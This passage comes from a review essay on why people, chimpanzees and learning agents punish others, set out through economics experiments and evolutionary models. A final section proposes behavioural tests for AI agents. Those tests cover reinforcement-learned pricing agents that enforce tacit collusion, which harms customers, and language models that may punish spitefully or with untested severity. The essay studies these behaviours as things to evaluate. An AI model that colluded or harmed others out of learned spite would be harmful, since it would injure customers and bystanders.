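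Defectors in a mostly defecting population punished cooperators much less often than cooperators in a mostly cooperating population punished defectors. If people punished only to enforce conformity, the two rates would be the same. Antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, was also more common where most partners cooperated. Participants did respond to the majority's behaviour, punishing defection more when cooperation was the norm. But the results rule out conformity as the main reason for punishing cooperators, at least among strangers who have not agreed on a rule of their own.

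### When punishment cannot narrow the gap

A free rider both breaks a rule and comes out ahead. To learn which of these provokes punishment, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, varied what a fine could achieve. Three players each chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 36 tokens if all cooperated and 20 if all defected. Defecting earned a player 8 more tokens than cooperating, whatever the other two did. Players then stated how much they would pay to punish each of the others in every possible case.

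For 120 of the 213 participants, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. For the other 93, each token removed one, so the punisher lost as much as the target. This left the gap between them unchanged, so an envious player would never pay to punish.

| Who punished whom | A token removed 2.5 or 3⅓ | A token removed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
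| Cooperators who punished cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors who punished defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors who punished cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

Most cooperators still punished defectors when doing so could not make payoffs more equal. Falk and colleagues conclude that these cooperators care more about retaliating than about inequality. Those who punished imposed almost the same damage in both conditions, 8.3 tokens in the first and 8.0 in the second, even though doing so cost about two and a half times as much in the second.

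That insensitivity to price is hard to reconcile with some formulas for vengefulness. Friedman and Singh's avenger chooses harm equal to $v/c$, so raising the price of a unit of harm from 0.4 to 1 should have cut the harm by 60%. But the average was close to the 8 tokens a player gained by defecting. Perhaps many punishers were trying to match the fine to the offence, though individual amounts ranged up to the maximum of 25.

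Over a third of the defectors were willing to punish in the first condition, and they punished cooperators about as readily as fellow defectors. In the second condition, only one of 46 defectors punished anyone. Falk and colleagues attribute this pattern to a wish to get further ahead of the target, which defectors could no longer do by imposing a fine in the second condition.

The price alone might also explain why defectors stopped punishing in the second condition. In the first condition, a player with unconditional spite punishes a defector if the weight $s$ exceeds 0.4, and a cooperator if $s$ exceeds 0.3. In the second, $s$ must exceed 1. A defector with a fixed weight of 0.5 would punish in the first condition but not the second, even without caring about the payoff gap. The design shows that envy cannot account for the cooperators' punishment, but it does not establish which kind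 of spite drove the defectors.

The share of spiteful players is also uncertain. Falk and colleagues reran the first condition with 102 people who reacted to what the others had actually done. About 70% of cooperators again punished defectors, but only 17.4% of defectors (4 of 23) punished cooperators. Asking for decisions in advance seems to inflate hostility more generally. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) found the same tendency in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants.

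### When the target never learns of the fine

Falk's cooperators might still have hoped to teach defectors a lesson that would last beyond the laboratory. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) removed that possibility by hiding the punishment from its target.

In their game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied each sum by a number between 2 and 6, and the trustee returned 0%, 25% or 50% of it. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff, at 0.10 francs for each 0.20 removed. In some games the trustee later received a message about any punishment. In others the trustee received no message and couldn't tell from the final payment whether they had been punished, because they didn't know the multiplier.

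In another set of games, a computer chose how much the trustee returned, so the trustee could end up just as far ahead without having wronged anyone. The three kinds of game lead to different predictions about whether people will punish a 0% return more than a 50% return.

| Motive | Trustee learns of the fine | Trustee never learns | Computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
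| Vengefulness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Envy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 111 men who played the punisher each made decisions in 54 games, with different people in each game. They punished unfair returns more than fair ones even when the trustee would never find out. They also spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice, so envy cannot explain all the hidden punishment. Much of it must have come from a wish to see the wrongdoer lose money.

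Deterrence mattered too, because participants punished unfair returns more often and more heavily when the trustee would learn of the punishment. Crockett and colleagues note that this difference may also have arisen because some punishers wanted the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money. If so, the design underestimates vengefulness.

Participants punished a trustee less for cheating the bystander than for cheating them. The number of players was the same in both cases, so the difference came from who had suffered. Hidden punishment in particular fell, which suggests that being the victim strengthens the desire for retribution.

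A few participants punished trustees who had returned half. This antisocial punishment was no heavier when the target would learn of it, whereas punishment of unfair trustees was heavier. Crockett and colleagues infer that these punishers wanted to do damage rather than discourage fairness, but there were too few cases to confirm this.

Participants' own explanations did not reliably match their behaviour. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 as a motive and retribution at 1.75. Deterrence ratings correlated with how much more they spent on punishment when the trustee would find out ($r=0.42$), but retribution ratings were unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment ($r=0.02$). People may not recognise a desire for revenge in themselves, or may not want to admit it.

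### Harm where nobody has done wrong

The experiments above all begin with someone behaving well or badly, but *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) began with no offence. Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they and their anonymous partners could each destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost and with no gain to themselves.

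In the open version of this "joy-of-destruction" game, players saw how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount between nothing and €1.60, and players saw only the total. If a student destroyed the full 80 cents, the total would exceed €1.60 slightly less than half the time, and the partner could then tell that the loss was not all bad luck.

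Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. In the hidden version, those who had earned little were no more destructive than the others, which counts against envy as the motive. Students also did not destroy more after suffering heavy losses, which counts against revenge. Abbink and Sadrieh suggest that people simply enjoyed being nasty.

But both players could destroy, so some may have done so because they expected their partner to. Abbink and Herrmann later ran the game once per pair, so that nobody could retaliate, and charged people a fifth of the damage they did. In the hidden version, 25.8% still destroyed, and over half of them expected their partner to do the same. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews this and many similar experiments. The most informative ones let only one of the two players do harm.

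In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to disable their partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings and prevented any attack in return. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this option, but nobody used it when only one did. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar fall in the share of participants who attacked, from about half to 4%. Most of the harm in both experiments was instrumental, with players striking first to protect themselves.

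Other one-sided experiments found more destruction, by 15.5% of players in Kessler and colleagues' study and about 11% in Chowdhury and colleagues' study. Destruction was free in Chowdhury and colleagues' study but cost money in Abbink and de Haan's game, which may partly explain the difference between those two. A minority of people do seem willing to harm a stranger who has done nothing and cannot hurt them, but that minority is much smaller than the 39.4% in the original experiment suggests.

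Scarcity makes such harm more common. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Prediger and colleagues of herders in southern Namibia, in which 40% of those from poor pastures paid to reduce another's income, compared with 23.3% of those from better pastures. Fear of being harmed explains only part of this gap. Among herders who did not expect others to harm them, 22% from poor pastures reduced another's income, compared with 7% from better ones. The groups were similar in culture and politics, but they were not randomly assigned to their land.

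"Money-burning" games are similar but make some players richer than others. In the first, by Zizzo and Oswald, players paid to destroy others' earnings and mostly targeted people with undeserved windfalls. Envy or a sense of fairness could explain this, but neither can explain why participants in Abbink et al. (2011) burned more when they were ahead than when they were behind, and readily destroyed equal distributions. Those patterns reversed when the researchers presented an equivalent choice as creating money instead of destroying it.

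Karakostas and colleagues found that, on average, participants used about 30% of their opportunities to destroy (34% in joy-of-destruction games and 23% in money-burning games). People destroyed less often when they had to pay for it or when others could observe them. Wording can matter as much as incentives, since Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell almost to zero in one study when the instructions described the money as belonging to the group. Rates from these games are therefore not a fixed measure of how spiteful people are.

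Karakostas and colleagues exclude games with a single round of punishment from their analysis. They point out that someone who fines an average contributor might be hostile, or might think that this player is worth encouraging and that the free riders won't change, and the fine looks the same in both cases.

### Chimpanzees and stolen food

The experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello mentioned earlier applied the same logic to chimpanzees. A caged chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table of food, putting the food out of every animal's reach. The researchers varied who had access to the food and how they got it.

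Chimpanzees that could collapse a table of food by pulling a rope almost never did so while they were eating from it themselves. Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that they pulled the rope about 30% of the time when they could see food but not reach it, whether another chimpanzee was eating the food or nobody was. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* reports that the rate was 50% when another chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away.

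Frustration is a better explanation than spite or envy for the 30% rate against a chimpanzee that was merely better off, because the rate was just as high when no other animal was eating and there was nobody to harm. Theft raised the rate by a further 20 percentage points, and that increase indicates retaliation.

An earlier experiment, described in the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), reached a similar result without any theft. Chimpanzees could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got nothing either way. They were neither altruistic nor spiteful. Scienceline's *Chimpanzee justice* (2012) reports that chimpanzees retaliate only for harm to themselves, whereas people will also step in when someone wrongs another person. Capuchin monkeys may be different, as Harper's reports that they sabotage others merely for having more food.

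These results provide little evidence of how much chimpanzees would give up for revenge, because an animal whose food is already gone loses only the effort of pulling a rope when it collapses the table. Punishers in the public goods games, by contrast, gave up money they could have kept.

### The dispute over what punishment is for

Experiments on motives do not directly show why punishment evolved. A punisher may want only to see a cheater suffer, while that desire persists because it deters cheating, just as hunger leads animals to eat without thinking about nutrition. Researchers disagree about whether punishment mainly supports cooperation in the group, protects the punisher or improves the punisher's competitive position.

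Fehr and his colleagues have argued that punishment serves to sustain cooperation, since players in their experiments punished free riders even when only strangers would benefit. Crockett and colleagues add that in most evolutionary models of this process, punishment makes defectors less successful, so there are fewer of them in later generations. This happens even if defectors don't know they were punished, so in these models a desire to harm wrongdoers in secret is not a mistake.

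Others think punishment protects the punisher. In the experiments of Krasnow et al. (2016), people who didn't know how someone would treat them inferred it from how that person treated others, and punished accordingly. When they did know, they based their punishment on that instead. People could therefore punish wrongs against strangers without any concern for the group, because someone who cheats a stranger may later cheat them. The psychologist Michael McCullough similarly argues in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) that the purpose of revenge is deterrence, and that institutions could satisfy the desire for it in other ways.

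In their 2019 paper on punishment, Raihani and Bshary argue that people also punish to improve their position relative to the target. A fine usually costs the target more than the punisher, so it improves the punisher's relative position whether or not the target reforms. If people punished to compete before they punished to enforce norms, as a 2018 article in *Undark* suggested, then antisocial punishment, in which people punish cooperators, is not a malfunction, because cooperators are competitors too.

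Raihani's experiments support part of this argument. In a 2012 study with Katherine McAuliffe, one player could steal from another, and the researchers varied whether the theft left the thief richer than the victim. Victims punished only thieves who ended up richer than they were, which suggested that people punish because they are behind rather than because they were wronged. This conflicts with the results of Falk and colleagues, whose cooperators punished even when doing so could not narrow the gap. A later experiment by Jonathan Bone and Raihani, published in 2015, found evidence that people punish out of a desire for both revenge and equality.

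How much a punisher gains on competitors depends on the size of the group. In the token game, a punisher who buys one point gains 2 tokens on the target but loses 1 token relative to each bystander. In a group of four, the average payoff of the other three falls by 1, the same amount the punisher loses. In a larger group, the punisher falls behind the average. Competition therefore explains punishment better when few individuals compete or when a punisher cares about one particular rival.

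The animal evidence does not settle whether punishment was first used to hold back competitors or for self-protection. If it began as a way to hold back competitors, one might expect chimpanzees to harm others that are better off, but in these experiments they did not. Their response to theft fits self-protection better. The capuchins' behaviour, however, fits the competitive account, and we cannot tell from any of these species what human ancestors did.

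The evidence suggests that people punish for several reasons. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, cooperators punished as if they wanted to retaliate, while defectors punished as if they wanted an advantage or simply wanted the target to lose. An account based only on cooperation does not easily explain why defectors punished, and one based only on relative position does not easily explain why cooperators paid for fines that could not change their relative position.

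### Models that let agents punish anyone

Researchers use evolutionary models to test whether a behavior would spread if successful strategies became more common. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) explains that such models show what is possible in theory, while experiments test what people do. The outcomes possible in a model depend on the strategies its designer allows.

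A common version of the public goods game has contributors, free riders and "loners", who stay out of the project and receive a small fixed income. None of the three can take over permanently, because free riders do better than contributors, loners do better than free riders who have nobody left to exploit, and contributors do better than loners once the free riders have gone. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) reviews models that add a fourth strategy, contributors who also punish free riders. The option to stay out helps these punishers become established because it periodically reduces the number of free riders.

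This fourth strategy is one of $3\times2\times2\times2=24$, because a player can contribute, free ride or stay out, and can punish or spare each of these three kinds of player. A model with the usual four omits the other 20, including every strategy that punishes contributors, so its designer has set $q$ to zero in the condition $D(p-q)>g$. Such a model can show that fines deter free riding if everyone aims them at free riders, but it cannot explain why anyone would aim them that way, because it includes no strategy that fines anyone else.

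David Rand and Martin Nowak lifted this restriction in 2011. According to Topaz's summary of their results, antisocial punishment became common, and most who practised it were loners. The loners kept contributors from spreading by punishing them.

A variation on the token game shows how this works. Suppose loners receive 25 tokens, and the people who take part share 1.6 tokens for every token they contribute. If two contributors meet two loners, and each contributor puts in 20 tokens, each gets back 32. Contributors do better than loners and will spread. Now suppose each loner buys two punishment points against each contributor. The contributors lose 12 tokens each and end with 20, while the loners spend 4 each and end with 21, so loners now do better than contributors.

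Punishment of contributors can persist among loners, even though a loner who left the punishing to others would keep all 25 tokens. When contributors are rare, most loners never meet one and so spend nothing on punishment. The few contributors meet loners everywhere and are punished nearly every time, which keeps contributors out. Free riders have less to gain from punishing contributors, because they would drive away their own source of income.

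This model does not require any player to like harming others. Punishing contributors persists because it protects another strategy from competition, much as the competitive account of punishment proposes. But this mechanism cannot fully explain the results from Athens or Muscat, because players there could not opt out of the game.

Topaz's own model applies a related idea to politics. Its "defenders" punish those who break democratic norms, and they win when the population contains only defenders and norm-breakers. A third group tolerates the norm-breakers and penalises those who confront them. Depending on how well this group does among norm-breakers, the defenders may disappear, all three may coexist, or norm-breaking may repeatedly fade and return. Enforcers who can beat rule-breakers may therefore still die out if bystanders penalise them for enforcing. Topaz notes that nobody has directly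 tested whether the people who excuse norm-breakers are the same people who penalise their opponents.

Reputation can reverse the advantage of punishing cooperators. Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen showed this in a 2012 model in which players may know how others have punished in the past. For example, suppose one player can give up 1 point to give another 3, and the second player can then give up 1 point to take 2 from the first. The first player is an opportunist, who helps only when doing so raises its own payoff, and it knows how the second player has punished before.

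| Second player's habit | Opportunist's payoff from helping | Opportunist's payoff from refusing | Opportunist's choice | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes nobody | −1 | 0 | Refuses | 0 |
| Punishes those who refuse | −1 | −2 | Helps | 3 |
| Punishes those who help | −3 | 0 | Refuses | 0 |
| Punishes everyone | −3 | −2 | Refuses | −1 |

Players receive help only if they punish refusals to help and nothing else. Opportunists who know of this habit do not refuse, so the player also avoids the loss that punishing them would bring. A player who punishes everyone gets no help, because helping that player brings no protection. A player who leaves punishment to others gets no help either, so reputation also solves the second-order free-rider problem. Frank's commitment argument attributes this benefit to a known taste for revenge, but here the taste produces it only when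 directed at those who refuse to help.

Punishing refusals is worthwhile only if opportunists know enough about the second player's habits. If they know these habits with probability $k$ and refuse whenever they don't, a second player who punishes refusals earns $3k-(1-k)$ on average. This is more than the 0 earned by punishing nobody only if $k$ exceeds one quarter. False information can be just as damaging, since others won't help a careful punisher if they believe that player punishes everyone.

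Players in the sixteen-city experiment never learned who had punished them, so nobody could earn a reputation for punishing fairly or lose one by punishing cooperators. The prospect of better treatment in later rounds therefore can't explain why players in Boston held back from punishing cooperators, though they may have brought with them habits formed in places where people do find out who punished them.

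## Behavioural tests for learning agents

Artificial agents are easier to experiment on than students or chimpanzees because a researcher can switch off an agent's learning, copy the agent, and replay the same moment hundreds of times, changing one detail each time. But the results are easy to misread. A statistic that seems to measure an agent's aim may mostly reflect its neighbours' behaviour, and an agent may keep punishing out of habit after it no longer has any reason to.

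### Four statistics from a record of play

The simplest statistic is the share of punishments directed at defectors. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tracked this share over 2,000 training episodes. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

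The share of punishment that falls on defectors depends on how many defectors there are, as well as on how accurately the agent targets them. For example, an agent might punish 60% of the defections it sees and 2% of the cooperative acts.

| Defections per 1,000 acts | Defections punished | Cooperative acts punished | Share of punishments that hit defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 77% |
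| 10 | 6 | 20 | 23% |

The agent's policy is the same in both rows. The share drops because almost every act is now cooperative, so a small error rate produces more punishments than a high rate of catching defectors. If $d$ is the fraction of acts that are defections, $p$ the rate at which the agent punishes them and $q$ the rate at which it punishes cooperative acts, then

$$\text{share}=\frac{dp}{dp+(1-d)q}.$$

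The share of an agent's punishments that fall on defectors depends partly on how common defection is. If nine acts in ten are defections, an agent that punishes everyone scores 90%. The share can also fall when enforcement succeeds, because there are fewer defections to punish. In some of Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations, the share fell as cooperation rose, which does not by itself mean that the agents were aiming worse.

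Exploration makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learners take some actions at random to keep learning what those actions bring. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations, the network that decides whether to punish explored at least 20% of the time. At that minimum, with two options, it would punish at random 10% of the time. An agent that had learned to punish every defector and no cooperator would then have $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, and at 1% defection only 8% of its punishments would hit defectors. Researchers should switch exploration off before measuring what an agent has learned.

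Reporting $p$ and $q$ separately avoids the base-rate problem. If the two rates count punishment from the whole group, they can also be used directly in the condition for deterrence, $D(p-q)>g$. Suppose the agent above is the only punisher in the token game. Its rates differ by 0.58, so if it punishes with five points, which remove 15 tokens, a free rider loses on average only 8.7 tokens more than a contributor. This is less than the 12 tokens gained by free riding, but seven points would be enough to deter it.

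Both rates still depend on what the observer counts as a breach. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained foraging agents under a taboo on a harmless berry. Punishing an agent for eating that berry adds to $p$ if the observer goes by the taboo, and to $q$ if the observer counts only eating poisonous berries as a breach. The rates should also be measured per opportunity to punish, because an agent in a grid game can punish only those within range and may meet idlers more often than cleaners.

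Where contributions vary by degree, researchers can fit a line to the points each player receives:

$$r_j = a + b\,c_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the punishment that player $j$ receives and $c_j$ is what $j$ contributed. A negative slope $b$ means that less generous players receive more. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, calculated this slope for language models playing the token game and found that its sign differed between models of different sizes.

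A slope near zero can hide a strong pattern, such as a player fining those who give nothing and those who give everything but sparing those in between. Pooling groups can also reverse the slope's sign. Suppose that in a strict group, a member who gives 20 tokens receives 1 punishment point and a member who gives 16 receives 3. In a lax group, a member who gives 4 receives none and a member who gives 0 receives 1. Each group punishes its lower contributor more, but a line fitted to all four members slopes upwards because the strict group gives more and punishes more. Comparing members of the same group in the same round avoids this reversal.

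The slope also leaves out what the punisher gave, so it does not measure antisocial punishment as Herrmann and colleagues define it. A player who gave 5 and fines someone who gave 8 is punishing antisocially, but if everyone else gave 20, the fine makes the slope more negative.

The fourth statistic is the correlation between the punishment an agent receives in one round and the punishment it hands out in the next. Researchers use it to look for retaliation, but a positive correlation can arise without retaliation. An agent that never contributes and always fines others will probably be fined in every round too, even if neither causes the other. Retaliation can also leave the correlation at zero. For example, an agent might spend five points on fines in every round but, after someone fines it, switch to fining the most generous players, who are the most likely to have punished it.

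Two checks help separate retaliation from other causes of punishment. The first is to look for punishment of generous players in the first round, which cannot be retaliation because nobody has been punished yet. Teo used this to argue that some models' antisocial punishment had another source. The second is to fine agents at random and compare what fined and unfined agents do next.

### Forcing a breach

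When agents mostly cooperate, there are few defections from which to estimate $p$, the probability that an agent punishes a defection. With 1% defection, 1,000 acts contain only ten defections, and if the agent punishes six of them, a 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 26% to 88%. If nobody defects, play provides no data for estimating $p$.

Researchers who study automated pricing often face this problem, because two sellers that both charge high prices look the same whether or not either would punish the other for undercutting. The sellers are the group, and a seller cooperates by keeping its price high. This cooperation hurts customers, but enforcing it raises the same questions as enforcing contributions to a common pot.

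Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's later prices in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so a difference could be traced to the cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut lowers one seller's price to 1.63. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next period, its response is 1, meaning it fully matched the cut.

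Even without any intent to punish, a seller that maximises only its current profit responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 of that cut, because this is its best reply. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds this baseline and undercutting is unprofitable. They also ran the test on agents that could not benefit from punishing and on agents they had instructed to punish, to see what results each group would produce.

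They then trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each only for its own profit, and varied the opponent. The table shows results from one training run of each kind, with each trained model playing against a copy of itself. A profit index of 0 is the competitive level, and 1 is what a monopolist would earn.

| Opponent during training | Profit index | Response to a 10% price cut | Seller that undercuts |
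|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| A seller that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Gains |
| A seller that cheats by undercutting | 0.96 | 1.00 | Loses |

The models in the last two rows earn the same profits, but only the one trained against a cheater punishes anyone. The other learned not to undercut a seller that would copy its price cuts. Enforcement appeared in only four of nine runs, and in a further test of four sizes of price cut, undercutting by up to 5% was still profitable.

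To test whether an agent responds only to breaches, a researcher has to force a harmless change as well as a breach. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports both tests on 1,024 pairs of sellers trained by Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The researchers switched off learning and forced one seller to cut its price. The other seller's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices usually recovered, a pattern that earlier researchers had interpreted as punishment followed by forgiveness. But when they forced a seller to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs.

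In the terms used above, $q$ was nearly as high as $p$, probably because in 914 pairs the two policies led prices back to the same pattern from any starting point, so prices would recover after any disturbance.

Similar responses to price rises and cuts do not rule out enforcement, because a rule requiring one exact price would treat both as breaches. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable deviation against each partner, holding the partner's policy fixed. The usual one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. Tran and Yu classed similar Q-learning sellers as punishers because a forced cut lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test is stricter because it covers every deviation against a fixed partner, and it indicates that these sellers deter only some breaches.

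The sellers' behaviour also depended more on the pairing than on either agent. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained sellers with sellers from other runs, an index of how far prices exceeded the competitive level dropped from 0.669 to 0.134. If an agent seems vengeful or forgiving with its training partner, evaluators should therefore test it with unfamiliar partners before describing this as its disposition.

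Harm can also follow a breach without being severe enough to deter it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishment in every run that reached an equilibrium, though its severity varied between runs. In about 20% of the runs where the tested deviation was profitable, the deviation was punished, but too weakly to deter it.

Replays can also show whether a response leaves the punisher worse off. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies pairs of trading agents that sell off their holdings, and forces one agent's first trade. It then compares what happens when the other agent responds as it has learned to with what happens when it sticks to the trades it would have made without this breach. The difference in each agent's trading costs shows how much the response hurts the target and how much it costs the punisher. If the punisher comes out ahead, self-interest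 explains the response, and we need not assume a taste for harm.

### What each motive predicts

Researchers can use forced breaches to find what triggers an agent's harm, but to find its purpose they have to change its effects. For an agent that punishes a richer free rider in the middle of a long game, the table lists the behaviour expected under each motive when one thing changes. "Deterrence" means punishing to secure later compliance, and the last column covers an agent that wants the target's resources.

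| Change | Deterrence | Vengefulness | Unconditional spite | Envy | Taking resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The round is the last | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops if nothing is left to take |
| The target never learns of the sanction | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Punishing costs more | Stops when the cost exceeds the gain from compliance | Stops at a cost set by $v$ | Stops at a cost set by $s$ | Stops at a cost set by $e$ | Stops when the cost exceeds the gain |
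| The punisher loses as much as the target | Continues if compliance is worth it | Continues if $v>1$ | Continues if $s>1$ | Stops | Continues if the gain is worth it |
| The target reforms | Stops | May continue, for the old offence | Continues | Continues while the target is richer | Continues |
| The target cannot reform | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| An innocent agent is richer | Spares it | Spares it | Harms it | Harms it | Harms it if it has something to take |
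| A harmless option, such as exclusion, solves the problem | Switches | Keeps harming | Keeps harming | Keeps harming while the target is richer | Switches |
| Nothing marks the rule-breaker | Stops or loses its aim | Stops or loses its aim | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Researchers have tried versions of some of these changes on artificial agents, including single-round fines, comparisons with a better-off peer and removing information about who broke the rule. The tests using hidden sanctions and sanctions that cannot narrow a gap come from experiments on people by Crockett and colleagues and by Falk and colleagues. The exclusion test follows from the definition of spite and seems not to have been tried on learning agents.

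*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gave language models a choice that resembles a final round. A model and its partner start with 100 points each, and each may give the other 50, which doubles in the transfer. The model has given and the partner has not, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then spend 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. The game ends there, so the model has no reason to punish as a deterrent.

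A model that spends points to harm its partner could still be vengeful, spiteful or envious, because the partner both betrayed it and ended up with more points. Offering the same choice after both players had given would help separate these motives, since each would then hold 150 points and only spite would give the model a reason to do so.

Hiding a sanction is harder with learning agents than with people. Teo told the models that targets would not know who had punished them, but the targets still lost tokens, and a target that learns from reward can respond to the loss alone. To hide a sanction completely, a researcher has to leave the loss out of the target's learning or switch that learning off.

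Raising the price of punishment eventually stops agents with any motive in the table, so this test measures a motive's strength better than it identifies the motive. Suppose removing one token from the target costs the punisher $c$ tokens. Under the utilities given earlier, a vengeful agent stops punishing when $c$ exceeds $v$, a spiteful agent when $c$ exceeds $s$ and an envious agent when $c$ exceeds $e/(1+e)$.

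Changing the units is a useful control, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change any of these thresholds. Tran and Yu did something similar with prices. One of their models, which had learned to charge its costs plus half a unit, kept adding half a unit when everything else cost ten times as much, a fixed habit that none of the motives predicts.

A sanction that cannot narrow the gap also costs the punisher more for each token removed. An agent that stops punishing may therefore be envious or may find the price too high, as with the defectors in the experiment by Falk and colleagues. A researcher could instead keep the price fixed and take 25 tokens from the free rider before the punishment stage, leaving it with 19 tokens against the contributors' 24. A vengeful contributor would still punish the free rider, but an envious one would not.

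Tests of reform can use two scripted targets in place of real ones, one that contributes after its first fine and one that never contributes. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes a punishment rule that offers a benchmark for the second case. The rule lowers the chance of punishing an agent whose defections have not fallen after earlier punishments, unless that agent seldom defects anyway. This restraint is built into the rule, so it is not evidence of what other learners want, but an agent punishing only to deter should ease off in a similar way.

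For the test with a richer, innocent agent, *neuralFOMO* (2025) proposes measures of envy-like preferences in language models, based on how their preferences change when they compare their outcomes with a peer's. To exclude instrumental harm, it would help to adapt the design of a study on people, *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026). Participants could spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of people who had relied on a language model to do a task, and were told that nobody would gain from this. Some may still have felt that the bonuses were undeserved, so the design rules out material gain as a motive but does not isolate spite.

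Tran and Yu ran a test close to the one in the last row. In a trading game, a language model instructed to punish responded clearly to a forced breach. When it could see only the total order flow, which also includes random trades, its response was indistinguishable from zero. The model was following instructions, but the result confirms that it needed the signal to direct its punishment at the breach.

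No single change in the table separates all five motives, but three choices in a final round with nothing to take would separate vengefulness, envy and spite. A vengeful or spiteful agent harms a rule-breaker who is poorer than itself, and an envious or spiteful agent harms an innocent who is richer. Only a spiteful agent harms an innocent who is poorer. This assumes the agent understands its situation and acts on what it values, and trained agents often fail to do either.

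### Habits in the final round

An agent trained only in long games where fining free riders increased its total reward may keep fining them in a final round, because nothing in its training made the final round different. If its observations do not include the number of rounds left, it cannot tell that the round is the last. Its persistence would look like vengefulness in the table, but it would not involve a preference for harm.

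Telling a language model that a round is the last may not change its behaviour. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models. The largest version contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it always lasted ten rounds. But when the instructions announced the final round, its contribution stayed at the usual level in all but one of the settings tested. If the last round doesn't affect how much a model contributes, it may well not affect whom the model fines. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark do defect in the last round, so the test may work better with them.

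Contributions can help check the final-round test. If an agent contributes less in the last round but punishes as before, it has recognised that the game is ending, so its punishment is less likely to be habit.

Changing the effect of the action would be a more direct test. Suppose the shooter still loses 1 reward for firing the fining beam in Cleanup, but the target no longer loses any, and the agent has seen this several times. An agent that fires to reduce its target's reward should stop, while one that fires out of habit should continue. The test requires an agent that can observe other agents' losses. For an agent that cannot, the goal may at most be something visible that usually accompanies a loss, such as a hit.

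### Threats that training never carries out

A test of whether an agent punishes may also fail to show how severely it would punish. For example, if the threat in the grim trigger described by Macé and colleagues works, no agent carries it out, so training never corrects its severity.

Even occasional breaches give an agent little incentive to become milder. Suppose everyone in the token game contributes and earns 32 tokens a round. One agent would punish a failure to contribute with 5 points and another with 50. Both threats are strong enough to deter, and if nobody ever fails to contribute, both agents earn the same. If someone fails by accident once in 1,000 rounds, the harsher agent loses on average 0.045 tokens a round more than the milder one, about 0.14% of its income. Ordinary variation in rewards could easily hide a difference that small. The member who made the mistake loses 15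 tokens if the milder agent punishes them and 150 if the harsher one does.

Researchers can measure how severe an unused threat is by forcing a breach and watching long enough to see whether the punishment ends. They should also vary the size of the breach and let the offender return to contributing, because an agent may respond mildly to one breach and without limit to another. Macé and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses during training.

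Such training may not carry over to new situations. None of Tran and Yu's models learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred a cheating rival, because the models rarely tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where price wars had been forced. Training agents to punish moderately could have the same problem. An agent that learned to forgive small accidental breaches might still respond to a large one with a severity that nobody had tested.

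### What the training reward leaves open

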